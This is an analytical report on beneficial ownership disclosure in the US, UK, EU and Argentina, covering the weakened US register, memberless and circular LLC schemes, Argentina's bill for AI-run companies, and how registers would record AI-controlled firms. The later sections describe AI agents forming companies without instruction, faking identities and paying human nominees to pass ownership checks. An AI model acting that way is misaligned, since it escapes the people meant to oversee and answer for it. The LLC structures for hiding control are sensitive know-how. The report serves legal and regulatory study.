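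GAO cites the case of Luis Reinaldo Ramirez, who helped launder about $16.5 million in drug money linked to Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. He created a series of shell companies in Wyoming, which the group used to move cash to bank accounts in Mexico. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The case is good evidence that serious criminals use American companies, but weaker evidence for the register, because he pleaded guilty in December 2023, before the database opened. Investigators had found him by other means, though ownership reports might have sped up their work.

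The register's history does not show how useful a complete register would have been, because nobody ever tested one on a large number of investigations. The agencies that had access hardly used the database after September 2024, but it was incomplete and its future was in doubt, so their low use is only weak evidence that the register had little value.

Transparency groups also fear the consequences abroad. Leddy (2026), in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, quotes Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S. as saying that the Treasury had produced "a blueprint" for cartels to finance their operations through anonymous companies. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against illicit finance, pointed out that FATF was evaluating the United States and could censure it. FATF's standard allows alternatives to a central register if they give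 the authorities rapid access to ownership information.

### How far the power to exempt extends

The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt further classes of company from reporting if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree in writing. Transparency International U.S. (2025) stresses that the Treasury Secretary must find that reporting by that class would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

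The Treasury reads the statute as a balance between the usefulness of the information and the burden on business. It relies on another passage in the Act that requires it to minimise burdens on reporting companies. If that reading is right, a heavy burden can outweigh reports of considerable value. But if "highly useful" is a separate condition, the Treasury cannot meet it by pointing to the burden, and must show that the reports would not help investigators much.

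Both other departments agreed that reports from American companies would not be highly useful, but GAO found no analysis in the interim rule to support this. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to fill the gap in ownership information. FinCEN refused, replying that the reports were not useful enough to justify the burden. This is a weaker claim than that they would not be highly useful.

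Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* raises further objections, including one based on *ejusdem generis*, the principle that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the items before it. The power to exempt other classes follows 23 specific exemptions, most of them for businesses that some authority already supervises or that carry little risk. Congress was trying to reach unsupervised LLCs with no staff. But it worded this power broadly and gave three departments a say in its use, which suggests that it expected some judgement.

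In their complaint, the states call the result repeal by rulemaking. The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) cites their figure that the rules exempt more than 99.9% of the companies originally covered. That figure strongly supports their argument, since an exemption normally leaves most of a rule in place. Nguyen (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*, quotes Oregon's attorney general as saying that the change hurts state investigators, but FinCEN had not yet opened the database to the states, so they stand to lose access that the Act promised them but that they had not begun to use.

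### Banks as the main remaining check

Since 2018, a separate federal rule has required banks and certain other financial institutions to identify and verify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. The rule remains in force after the changes of 2025 and 2026, and the Treasury now relies on it heavily.

Since 13 February 2026, a bank has had to check a company's beneficial owners only when the company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on what the bank was told, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it. FinCEN's stated reasons included industry complaints and a presidential order on cutting regulation, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN grants exceptive relief to streamline beneficial ownership verification requirements*. If Lang sold Larkspur and the buyer then opened a second account for it at the same bank, the bank could keep using Lang's details unless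 something made it suspicious or its procedures required a fresh check.

FinCEN must still revise the rule to fit the narrowed Act. It had not begun by June 2026, but said in August that it would return to the task.

Bank records are a poor substitute for a register in some respects. An investigator who wants to know who owns Larkspur must first work out which bank it uses. If it has no account with a covered institution, there is no bank record. A bank also learns who owns a company only when the company opens an account, which may be long after its creation. The experiments with shell companies also showed that banks can be careless.

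The American Bankers Association argues that banks alone cannot carry the burden of identifying the owners of high-risk companies (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The Act was meant to move some of that burden onto the companies.

### New York and the other states

New York was the first state to pass a version of the federal law. Its LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026, but with a narrower scope than the legislature had intended (Pillsbury, 2026). The legislature had adopted the federal definition of a reporting company, including any later amendments, so when the Treasury removed American companies from the federal rule, New York's law excluded them too.

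The state law never covered corporations, and it now applies only to LLCs formed abroad and registered in New York. Those LLCs report only owners who are not US persons. An LLC that Lang formed in New York would have nothing to file.

A few other jurisdictions require more disclosure. Washington, D.C., requires companies to name anyone who owns more than 10% or has control, but it accepts another company as the owner, so an entry may not identify the person behind that company. Alaska requires corporations to list everyone who holds at least 5% of the shares. Kansas applies the same threshold to LLC members, and Arizona uses a 20% threshold for manager-run LLCs. However, lists of shareholders or members do not show which of them are nominees.

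Beneficial ownership bills in California and Maryland failed, and one in Massachusetts was under study in September 2025. Officials in New York, California and Washington, D.C., told GAO that their proposals were mainly meant to increase transparency and identify problem landlords. A state law has limited reach because an owner can form a company in whichever state requires the least disclosure.

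### Property purchases

Home purchases are a good test of disclosure because they are public even when the buyer is a company. In 2016 FinCEN began issuing temporary "geographic targeting orders", which required title insurers to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. FinCEN focused on these purchases because no lender checks the buyer. The orders started in Manhattan and Miami and later spread to other areas.

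If many of these companies belonged to people hiding money, their purchases should have fallen where the orders applied. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi tested this in their 2022 paper *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*. They compared changes in the affected counties with changes elsewhere, which was possible because the orders reached different counties at different times. They found no clear evidence that the orders reduced cash purchases by companies.

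This result may mean that few of the buyers had anything to hide. Those who did may have expected nobody to check or use the reports, or they may have given the insurer a nominee's name. The study measures deterrence, so it cannot show how often a report helped the police with a case. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that criminals will leave a market as soon as they have to name an owner, especially where nobody verifies the answer.

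In 2024 FinCEN adopted a nationwide rule to replace this patchwork. It covered almost any mortgage-free transfer of residential property to a company or trust, whatever the price. FinCEN expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year and a first-year cost of $428 million to $690 million, or very roughly $500 to $860 per transfer.

A Texas title company sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the rule down in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent*. Larkspur can therefore buy a house for cash without telling any federal agency that it belongs to Lang, unless a temporary order covers the area. To buy a house in Britain, it would have to join the register of overseas entities.

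## Companies without a human owner: American LLC law and Argentina's 2026 bill

FATF's definition of a beneficial owner assumes that every chain of ownership ends with a human. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows companies with no human at the end of the chain. In May 2026, Argentina's government proposed a law for companies run by AI.

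*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern 2014) starts from the fact that a program can hold and send bitcoins without a bank account, so no bank has to check who the customer is. In practice, the program can have its own money. It still cannot own a building or sign a lease, because the law does not treat software as a person. But an LLC is a legal person, and Bayern's idea was to let the software run an LLC with no members.

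### How the last member leaves

Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) sets out four steps. Suppose Vera Lang has a program that can manage storage units by setting rents, paying bills and hiring contractors.

1. Lang forms Juniper LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has Juniper adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC internally, under which Juniper does whatever the program decides.
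3. She transfers to Juniper the computers that run the program and the rights to its code.
4. She gives up her membership, and nobody replaces her.

Juniper can still own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but nobody inside the company can overrule the program. Regulators can still restrict Juniper, creditors can take it to court, and the state can seek to dissolve it.

The program does not have to be intelligent. Bayern suggests that a simple one that brokers cloud storage would do. The company would need some way to answer lawsuits, because it could lose by default if it ignored a claim, but Lang could put a lawyer on retainer before she left.

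The method relies on American states letting the founders of an LLC write its internal rules. It would need to work in only one state, because courts elsewhere generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on the law, thinks Juniper would not survive the fourth step. According to Bayern, Scherer's argument relies partly on definitions. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member would stop being an LLC. Other states' laws seem to be written on the assumption that either members or managers are in charge.

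Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the rules that deal with memberless companies directly. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, but he reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Virginia's law sets no default time limit. Some states also let people form an LLC before it has any members, which allows firms to keep "shelf" companies for later use. Even dissolution would not end Juniper at once, since a dissolved LLC can hold property and go to court while someone winds it up, which can take years.

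Scherer objects more broadly that courts would reject the result as absurd, even if the statute's wording allowed it. Bayern answers with the example of a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who the owner is and sue. Bayern asks whether the seller would get the house back and keep the money too if the court dissolved the company. He also doubts that the neighbours would have any legal claim, since nobody has wronged them.

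Bayern has the better argument about definitions. His evidence about what lawmakers would tolerate is weaker, because most of the rules he cites deal with temporary gaps, and he accepts that a shelf company is different from one that operates by itself. A legislature that lets a company go 90 days without a member may well not have meant to let it do so for decades. The house example shows why a court might leave old sales alone, but the court could presumably do that and still order the company to wind up. Both men were predicting how judges would treat a structure that no court had yet considered.

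### Members who exist only on paper

Bayern also describes ways to keep a formal member and still leave the software in control. Lang could form two companies, Juniper and Hazel, and give each an operating agreement that requires it to follow the program's decisions. She would then make each company a member of the other and withdraw from both. Each company would still have a member, so Scherer's objection about memberless companies would no longer apply.

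American corporation laws limit this kind of circular ownership by barring a company from voting its own shares through another company it controls. The typical LLC law has no such ban, according to Bayern, and the scheme would work even if neither company ever voted. If Lang formed the two in different states, that would also complicate a court case against them.

Global Witness treated the circular structures it found on the UK register as a warning sign. With Juniper and Hazel, however, software could be giving the instructions, and the circle might accurately describe who owns them. Their register entries would look the same if the circle concealed another owner.

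Another method is to have so many members that they cannot act. In Bayern's example, an LLC pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members, and its agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. It pays 20 of them a little more to vote against everything. Eleven votes against are enough to block a change, so no proposal can pass. Four supporters of the project could get much the same result by requiring unanimous consent before anyone interferes with the software.

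Keeping one human member would be simpler but less secure for the software, because that person could normally rewrite the agreement and take the assets.

Finally, Lang could organise a company that in practice has no members and falsely name Tom Reed as one. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would first have to suspect the arrangement and then prove it. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), Bayern says that regulators would find it very hard to prevent such structures, partly because founders can choose from so many jurisdictions. This practical argument is stronger than his reading of any one statute because it does not depend on a court agreeing with him.

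### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, agrees with Bayern about what the law allows but is alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) uses the title phrase for legal entities with no human controllers. A shorter article for lawyers, also called *Algorithmic entities* (2018), extends the argument from LLCs to corporations and describes a consensus among legal scholars that anyone can legally put an algorithm in charge of one. This overstated the agreement, since Scherer had published his objections the year before.

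LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies with human controllers is greatest. According to *Algorithmic Entities*, a company gives an algorithm an identity it can use to trade and build up wealth while hiding that it is an algorithm. A supplier who looked up Juniper would see an ordinary company name and address.

Bayern quotes LoPucki's warning that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. He defers discussion of the overall dangers, but argues that lawmakers should respond to specific abuses and notes that they could repeal the statutes he relies on. The two positions are compatible, because if the law does permit companies without a human owner, LoPucki's fears are a reason to change it.

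*How to Count AIs* (2026), a more recent proposal, recommends an "Algorithmic Corporation" that AIs would run but humans would own. It could hold property and go to court in its own name, and is intended partly to help the law connect an AI's actions to the humans responsible for them. A beneficial ownership register could record such a company in the usual way if the declared owners were the real ones.

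### What the Argentine bill allows

On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's 1972 companies law. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, had already announced a plan to let non-human agents form companies. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* reports that the law at the time did not permit this and quotes his forecast that AI agents would account for 90% of GDP in ten years.

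Milei described the new companies in the Financial Times on 4 June. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he called them "non-human corporations", run by AI agents or robots, and wrote that they could have human shareholders but would not need any.

The bill would let a company operate through autonomous algorithms or AI agents without employees, but the company would have to put the word "Automated" in its name, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval. The name would tell the public that the company is run this way, which no beneficial ownership register records. The rule depends on the company's honesty, though, and a company run by the kind of concealed algorithm that worries LoPucki would leave the word out.

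It is less clear whether an automated company needs human shareholders. Marval mentions only employees and other human resources, but The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) agrees with Milei that AI agents could own and operate a company with no shareholders.

The bill also creates a type of company for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that run on code stored on a blockchain. Some DAOs make decisions by code, others by a vote of people who hold digital tokens. Article 260 requires the company to have human administrators, and the founding document must identify a promoter, the person who signs it and sets the company up. A company subject to anti-money-laundering rules must also have a compliance officer.

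If a DAO cannot pay its debts, creditors can claim against the company's own assets, which also cover damage caused by its code. Administrators are liable for their own fraud, abuse of power or breaches of the law. The Next Web stresses that the promoter has unlimited liability for obligations the company takes on at its formation. But this liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered, so later creditors cannot rely on it. The Next Web also cites legal commentary that directors of automated companies would still be liable for the AI systems they set up or oversee.

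Milei also wrote that companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners. If AI agents held all of a company's shares, there might be no human owner to disclose. The DAO rules are more specific. They require the code to prevent anyone from acquiring or transferring a stake without first passing an identity check, and removing this safeguard is a ground for dissolving the company. The check establishes who each member is, but a member could still be a nominee.

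Two other provisions could make owners harder to trace. The bill would let single-member companies own stakes in other single-member companies, which would make long chains of ownership easy to build. Marval reports that it would also bar public registries from issuing rules that restrict or add conditions to what the law allows, which might stop a registry from asking automated companies for more information about their owners. A rival bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, would cover similar companies but puts more emphasis on identifying the real owners and the humans responsible.

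### Milei and Harari

Milei mainly argues that AI businesses need limited liability, which protects owners from losing more than they put into a company. He compared the plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and cited a 2023 ruling by a federal court in California, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. The court found that a DAO could be a general partnership, whose members do not have limited liability.

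The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June. He warned that legal status would give AI agents broad access to financial, economic and political systems, and that a country which granted it could become an "AI-state" governed by non-human corporations. He also argued that companies need a clearly accountable human. He noted that the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

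Milei answered on 18 June in an official communiqué, Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He made four main points:

- If AI-run companies are riskier, people have more need of a legal entity with assets they can claim.
- Humans exploit loopholes too, and nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron fraud.
- Harari says that an AI cannot go to prison, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. If so, Milei argues, it has more to lose than a human executive and would probably be more careful.
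- The Dutch East India Company did harm because the state had given it an army and the power to govern. An ordinary company has neither, and a court can seize its assets or dissolve it.

The fourth point answers the historical comparison well. The first is weaker than it looks. Milei says he would rather have a claim on an AI company's assets than "no protection at all", but in *Sarcuni*, a case he cites, the alternative was that the members could be personally liable. If a DAO with $50,000 in assets caused $10 million of damage, limited liability would leave its victims with at most $50,000, whereas members treated as partners could owe the rest.

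The argument about bankruptcy assumes that the AI would end with the company. A program that ran 100 companies might lose little when one of them failed, and someone could run a copy of it in a new company the next day. Harari's own claim that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy has the same weakness.

Neither side's argument depends much on who owns the companies, and Milei's communiqué does not mention disclosing owners. An outsider would need to know who the owners were to tell whether a supposedly non-human company was a front for a person.

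### The bill in the Senate

The Senate's General Legislation Committee began work on the bill on 24 June. Alejandro Ramírez, head of the government's companies inspectorate, told senators that the bill would not change the existing rules on civil and criminal liability (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*). Sturzenegger saw no reason to think that AI-run companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The plan met objections over liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The senate of Corrientes province was concerned that parts of the bill would take powers away from the provinces.

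After a pause, the committee returned to the bill in August. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, then announced a concession. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported on 20 August that the government would require every automated company to have a responsible person, which would rule out companies with no human involvement.

The details may not guarantee that. Bullrich spoke of "physical" persons, meaning humans, but El Día also reports that the responsible person could be a legal entity. It adds that the management body would need at least one such entity able to control the automated systems. If a company can fill the role, someone still has to find out who controls that company. Two automated companies might be responsible for each other, much as Juniper and Hazel own each other, unless the final text forbids it.

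The bill was still in committee at that point, and more weeks of debate were planned. It is unclear how far it had progressed by December 2026.

### What an ownership form would contain

American LLCs no longer report their owners to the Treasury, so Juniper would file nothing there. But suppose each of these companies had to fill in a form that followed FATF's rules, with a 25% ownership threshold and a senior manager listed if no beneficial owner could be identified.

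| Company | Likely entry |
| --- | --- |
| LLC with no members | No owner, and perhaps no manager to name instead |
| Two LLCs that own each other | Each names the other, with no person at the end of the chain |
| LLC with 1,000 paid members | No owner, since each holds about 0.1%; a manager if there is one |
| LLC that falsely names Reed as its member | Reed |
| Argentine automated company with one human shareholder | The shareholder |
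| Argentine automated company with no human shareholders | No owner; under the August proposal, a responsible person, who may turn out to be a company |
| Argentine DAO | Any member with a large enough stake, or else a human administrator |

An LLC with four equal human members would have to name all of them under the EU's new threshold. Under the UK's threshold it would have to name none, unless the members' promise not to interfere with the software counted as an agreement on how to vote.

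A register would show Lang, Juniper's founder, only if it required the company to report its owners before she left and kept old entries. Her departure also might not be genuine. Bayern notes that people can receive a company's profits without being members or having a vote, so Juniper's operating agreement could require the program to send all the company's profits to Lang. She might also keep a password that let her change the code. She would then arguably have "ultimate effective control", and the form should name her.

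Juniper's public file would not settle the matter, because the model LLC law requires founders to file only basic details such as the company's name, address and registered agent, not the operating agreement. An investigator would need to see that agreement, find out where the money went and check who could alter the program.

The Argentine DAO would be easier to trace, with a named promoter, human administrators and members who had all passed an identity check. The authorities could also demand information about how its technology works. But they would need a court order for any code that is a trade secret or protected by intellectual property rights, which could include the code that determines what the company does.

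## What the registers would show if an AI directed a company

An AI-controlled company, meaning one whose decisions an AI system makes in practice, need not look as strange as Juniper LLC, which has no members. It may have a shareholder with a genuine passport, an office address and accounts that arrive on time. In an article for the Tax Justice Network in May 2025, Andres Knobel described four ways in which AI could be involved in a company:

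1. A person controls the company and uses AI to create a false identity for registering it.
2. A person controls the company, and AI automates the work of designing and registering it.
3. A person registers the company but lets only AI control it.
4. An AI both registers the company and controls it.

Knobel considers faking an identity with AI much like hiring a nominee, and automated registration much like forming shelf companies in bulk for later sale. In both cases, a human still controls the company. An AI controls the company only when it makes the company's decisions, regardless of who fills in the forms.

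Knobel is concerned with systems that act with substantial autonomy, in ways that even their developers cannot always predict, explain or control. He argues that a founder with no technical background who only pays for such a system would have no real influence over the company's decisions. By contrast, with simple automation, such as a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, whoever chose the prices is still in control, much like the settlor of a trust who leaves instructions.

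If an AI directed a company, a founder who owned all the shares would in most cases still be the beneficial owner, and the register would be correct to name him or her. Someone who owns all the shares can normally dismiss the directors, cancel the AI service or close the company. According to the UK government's guidance, a right to control a company can make someone a person with significant control (PSC) even if he or she never uses that right.

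An AI that forms a company without being asked is a harder case. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), also by Knobel, describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test the shoe's appeal by selling it, which requires a company and a bank account. It might impersonate a human, buy a shelf company or hire a nominee over the internet. The user would own no shares in the company and might not know that it exists.

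### Agents that form companies and hire people

In August 2025, Knobel described the shoe company as something that might happen in the near future. According to JBizNews, ClawBank, which builds financial services for AI agents, announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio without any direct instruction. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) adds that Manfred obtained a federal tax number within seconds, opened an insured bank account in the company's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. It is unclear who counts as the "responsible party" on the tax form.

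ClawBank has a commercial interest in this story. The Ohio registration is good evidence that the company exists, but it cannot show whether a human at ClawBank decided when to form it or for what purpose. The same limit would apply to any register that listed an AI-controlled company.

Other firms sell company formation by AI as an ordinary product. Meow, a San Francisco start-up, launched a banking platform for AI agents on 8 April 2026. Until then, according to the Miami Herald, banks had wanted a human to sign. On 28 May, Arvanaghi (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that an agent could form a company and open its bank account in a single conversation.

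Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* recommends one company per agent, all held by a parent company that the human operator owns. Meow asks who the beneficial owner is and verifies identity, and the process takes about 15 minutes. Meow's file should therefore identify the operator. The Treasury's register would have no record of these companies, because American companies no longer report to it. An operator with 100 agents could lawfully own 100 companies, and the debts of one would not normally fall on the others.

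*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Luna, an AI agent that hires employees and decides stock and prices at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. The shop opened in April 2026 as a declared experiment, so people can learn of Luna's role without a register.

An AI agent that needed a nominee could advertise for one. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the site's own count. It also notes that a company or developer is usually behind the agent.

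The number of sign-ups on RentAHuman overstates how much work is available. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the site reported more than 70,000 registered people. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter earned nothing.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Software had submitted 99 of them directly, without using the web page. A person may have been directing that software, so the 99 may include tasks that did not come from autonomous AIs. Software can also operate a web page, so the count may miss some tasks. Only 37 tasks were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the job.

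Mehta and Deshkumar also found a few tasks that involved impersonation or getting past login checks. Four concerned lending an identity, and one sought help with a login check. They had direct evidence of humans misusing the site, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents acting on their own.

An AI that hires a real person may be a bigger problem for a company register than one that forges a document. Knobel warns that where people can form companies and open bank accounts online, an AI could submit a false name with a fabricated passport image. That might fool an official who only looks at the image, but it should be much less likely to pass the UK identity check. But if an AI hires Tom Reed, he can pass that check with his own passport. Neither Knobel's articles nor the marketplace study measures how often an AI could pass a remote check by itself.

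### Five situations

The table shows what each register would probably contain in December 2026. These are inferences from the rules described so far, not findings from known cases. The US column applies only to foreign companies registered in a state, since Bisanz and colleagues confirm that nobody else reports. It also assumes the people involved are not US persons.

| Situation | UK | EU | US | What might reveal more |
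| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An owner lets an AI decide | The owner, with a verified identity | The owner | The owner | Contracts with the AI supplier; who can stop a payment |
| A paid nominee follows an AI's instructions | The nominee, with a verified identity | The nominee, as owner | The nominee | Who paid for the shares and who gets the profits |
| The owner's identity is invented or stolen | The false name, unverified, at some older companies; a new company should fail the check | The false name, where nobody checks documents | The false name | Checking the face and document; contacting the real person |
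| The company declares no registrable owner | "No PSC", plus its directors | Usually a senior manager | Whoever runs the company | The shareholder list; who can replace the managers |
| Copies of one AI run many companies with different nominees | Many unconnected owners, with verified identities | Many unconnected owners | Many unconnected owners | Comparing payments, addresses and documents across companies |

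When an owner lets an AI make a company's decisions, the register entry is correct but does not show the AI's role, because registers record who owns or controls a company, not how it makes decisions. Most such companies will have nothing to hide. If Vera Lang openly owned Millbrook Ltd and let an AI decide its warehouse rents, an investigator could ask her about it.

The AI's supplier could sometimes be a controller too. UK government guidance from March 2026 normally excludes suppliers and professional advisers from the people who count as having significant influence or control, but the exclusion may not apply if the role differs materially from the usual one. A firm that sells Millbrook the same AI service as thousands of other customers is an ordinary supplier. If an individual supplier could rewrite the AI's instructions whenever he wanted, and Millbrook always did what the AI decided,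 he would have a much weaker claim to be an ordinary supplier. The guidance does not mention AI.

A company with no registrable owner gives investigators less information to start from, but still some. In the UK, its directors must verify their identity. Under the EU's directive, registers can demand board minutes, contracts and powers of attorney. The minutes might show that the managers approved every proposal from one source almost immediately. But an AI could also write ordinary-looking minutes, so investigators should compare them with bank instructions sent at the time.

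Copies of one AI are the hardest to find by checking companies one at a time, because 300 companies with 300 different nominees look unconnected. The connection might appear in other data, for example if the companies all used the same bank and paid the same supplier on the same day. In the EU, a researcher who could view only one company at a time would probably miss it.

### Is the nominee's entry false?

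Suppose an AI agent that no human directs pays Reed £500 to own all the shares in a new company, Alderton Ltd. Reed votes as the agent tells him, sends the profits to a cryptocurrency wallet the agent operates, and registers himself as Alderton's PSC. UK law attributes a nominee's shares to the person he holds them for, so that entry would be false if Lang were giving the orders, but it may well be true when an AI gives them.

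Schedule 1A to the *Companies Act 2006* sets conditions for significant control, one of which "an individual" must meet. An AI is not an individual, so Alderton cannot register it. The nominee rule covers a share that a person holds "as nominee for another", which naturally reads as "another person". In law, a person is a human being or a body such as a company. If there is no such person, the rule has no one to attribute the shares to and they remain Reed's. He owns 100% of Alderton, which makes him a PSC.

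The rule on votes leads to the same result, because it applies only where "a person controls a right", and the instructions Reed follows do not come from a person.

A court might try to read "another" to include an AI. This would make the register worse, because Reed's shares would count as the AI's, no individual would hold them, and Alderton could argue that the correct entry was "no PSC". The narrow reading at least keeps a real name on file, and it fits the language elsewhere in the Act. *Meaning of "subsidiary" etc*, a schedule about company groups, treats someone as a nominee if they can exercise rights only on another's instructions, and calls these "his instructions".

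The better argument against Reed's entry is that a human probably controls the agent. If Lang set up the agent, can change its goals and receives its profits, Reed is following her instructions through software, and the entry is as false as if she had emailed them to him herself. If she only told an agent to make money, and it formed Alderton without her knowledge, it is hard to call its orders hers. In cases between these two, a court would have to decide how much control she kept. The power to switch the agent off would be good evidence against her, though it might not be enough if Reed could still vote without her consent.

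The American rule on nominees is more explicit. It covers an individual who acts "on behalf of another individual", according to the statute's text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. Reed would not be acting for another individual, so under that wording a report naming him as the owner would be correct.

From July 2027, EU rules will require nominees to disclose more. The European Union's *Article 66 Nominee obligations* (2024) requires nominee shareholders and directors to tell the company their status, who their nominator is and who the nominator's beneficial owners are. The company must pass this on to the register. The article is written for nominators that are people or are owned by people. Reed could admit to taking orders from an AI, but he would have no one to name as the nominator or its beneficial owners.

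The financial regulator of St Kitts and Nevis (FSRC), in its summary of FATF's disclosure option, describes the nominator as the one "on whose instructions" a nominee acts. This test suits the problem better than one based on who owns the shares, because Reed knows he takes orders even if he doesn't know who or what sends them. But FATF's rules do not settle whether an AI can be a nominator.

This is an interpretation of the texts, not settled law, and it matters most for prosecutions. To prove that Reed's entry was false, the authorities might first have to find the human behind the agent, whom they hoped the register would identify. Reed could say, perhaps truthfully, that he dealt only with software. Slovakia's procedure for public contractors avoids much of this difficulty, because Alderton would have to prove that Reed was the real owner. It would probably fail, because Reed did not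 pay for the shares or keep the profits.

### Searching five million companies

A registrar might instead test every company and investigate those that look AI-controlled. Suppose a country has 5 million companies, of which 1,000 are AI-controlled. The test flags 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and the test is more accurate than anyone should expect.

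Suppose a register lists 5 million companies, 1,000 of them controlled by an AI, and a screening test flags 95% of those 1,000 and 1% of the rest. The test would flag 950 AI-controlled companies and 49,990 others, so about one in 54 flagged companies would be AI-controlled. If each case took an investigator two days, checking them all would occupy more than 460 investigators for a year.

The problem is that AI-controlled companies are so rare. Even a test that caught all 1,000 would still produce 49,990 false alarms. For half of the flagged companies to be AI-controlled, the test could wrongly flag only about one ordinary company in 5,300.

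There are two ways to improve the results:

| Method | AI-controlled companies found | False alarms | Share of flagged companies that are AI-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test on all 5 million | 950 | 49,990 | 1.9% |
| A second test, equally accurate, on those flagged | about 903 | about 500 | 64% |
| One test on 20,000 high-risk companies, 500 of them AI-controlled | 475 | 195 | 71% |

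The second test helps this much only if its mistakes have different causes from those of the first. If both tests flag payments at all hours and near-identical documents, an honest company with automated bookkeeping might fail both, and so might hundreds of clients of the same accountant. These signs will also become less informative as more ordinary companies use AI for routine work.

In the example, concentrating on high-risk companies misses at least the 500 AI-controlled companies outside the group. The registrar also needs a sound reason for choosing the group, such as that the companies share a payment account or that the same small agent verified their owners.

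Companies House could write to all 50,940 companies, since it has sent far more letters than that about identity verification. But asking whether an AI controls the company will not expose Reed, who can answer no and could even have the AI write his reply. A flag should therefore lead to a request for evidence that is hard to invent afterwards, not to a penalty or a closed bank account.

### Recording who benefits

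In the Tax Justice Network article, Knobel mainly proposes defining beneficial owners partly by who benefits from a company. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to receive dividends. People who use AI-controlled companies will mostly want the profits, so payments may lead to a person even when votes and instructions do not. Registers would need to record much more than the owner's passport details, including the company's assets, bank accounts and dividends.

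A test based on who receives the money would be useful at Alderton if the wallet eventually paid Lang. She would be a beneficial owner because she received the money, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent's orders were really hers. Under the UK government's guidance, however, a controller need not be seeking any economic benefit. A register would need to test for both benefit and control to cover controllers who take no money as well as recipients who have no control.

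Deciding which benefits count is difficult. If only dividends count, Lang can have Alderton pay her a consultancy fee instead. If every payment counts, the definition covers employees, landlords and lenders. A threshold would help, but Lang could divide the money among several relatives. And if the agent reinvests everything, nobody benefits yet. In Knobel's shoe example, the user who started it all might never receive any money.

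Knobel also suggests that people who benefit from the company could be liable for harm it causes. That seems fair for someone who takes most of the profits, but harsh for a charity that receives an unexpected donation from an AI. Collecting bank details would be more intrusive than publishing the basic ownership data that the EU's highest court considered in 2022. A government that adopted this proposal would probably have to restrict those details to investigators, so outsiders could not check them.

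### Requiring one accountable human

In ACAMS Today, Knobel proposes as a minimum requirement that every company have at least one human who is accountable for it. Countries could require that this person live in the country and that a licensed professional confirm the person is human. The check would be repeated whenever ownership changed, because otherwise an AI could buy a shelf company. The rule would also put a human into circular ownership structures.

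His main argument is that prison does not deter an AI, and one AI could create hundreds of companies, each with limited liability. If a person had to answer for each company, that person would have a reason to refuse.

Reed meets every part of this requirement because he lives in the UK, is human and will sign for £500. As Knobel says, the professional has something to lose, but only if the professional's job is to find out who controls the company. Confirming that Reed is human repeats the identity check. If Reed has no savings, making him liable gives Alderton's victims very little.

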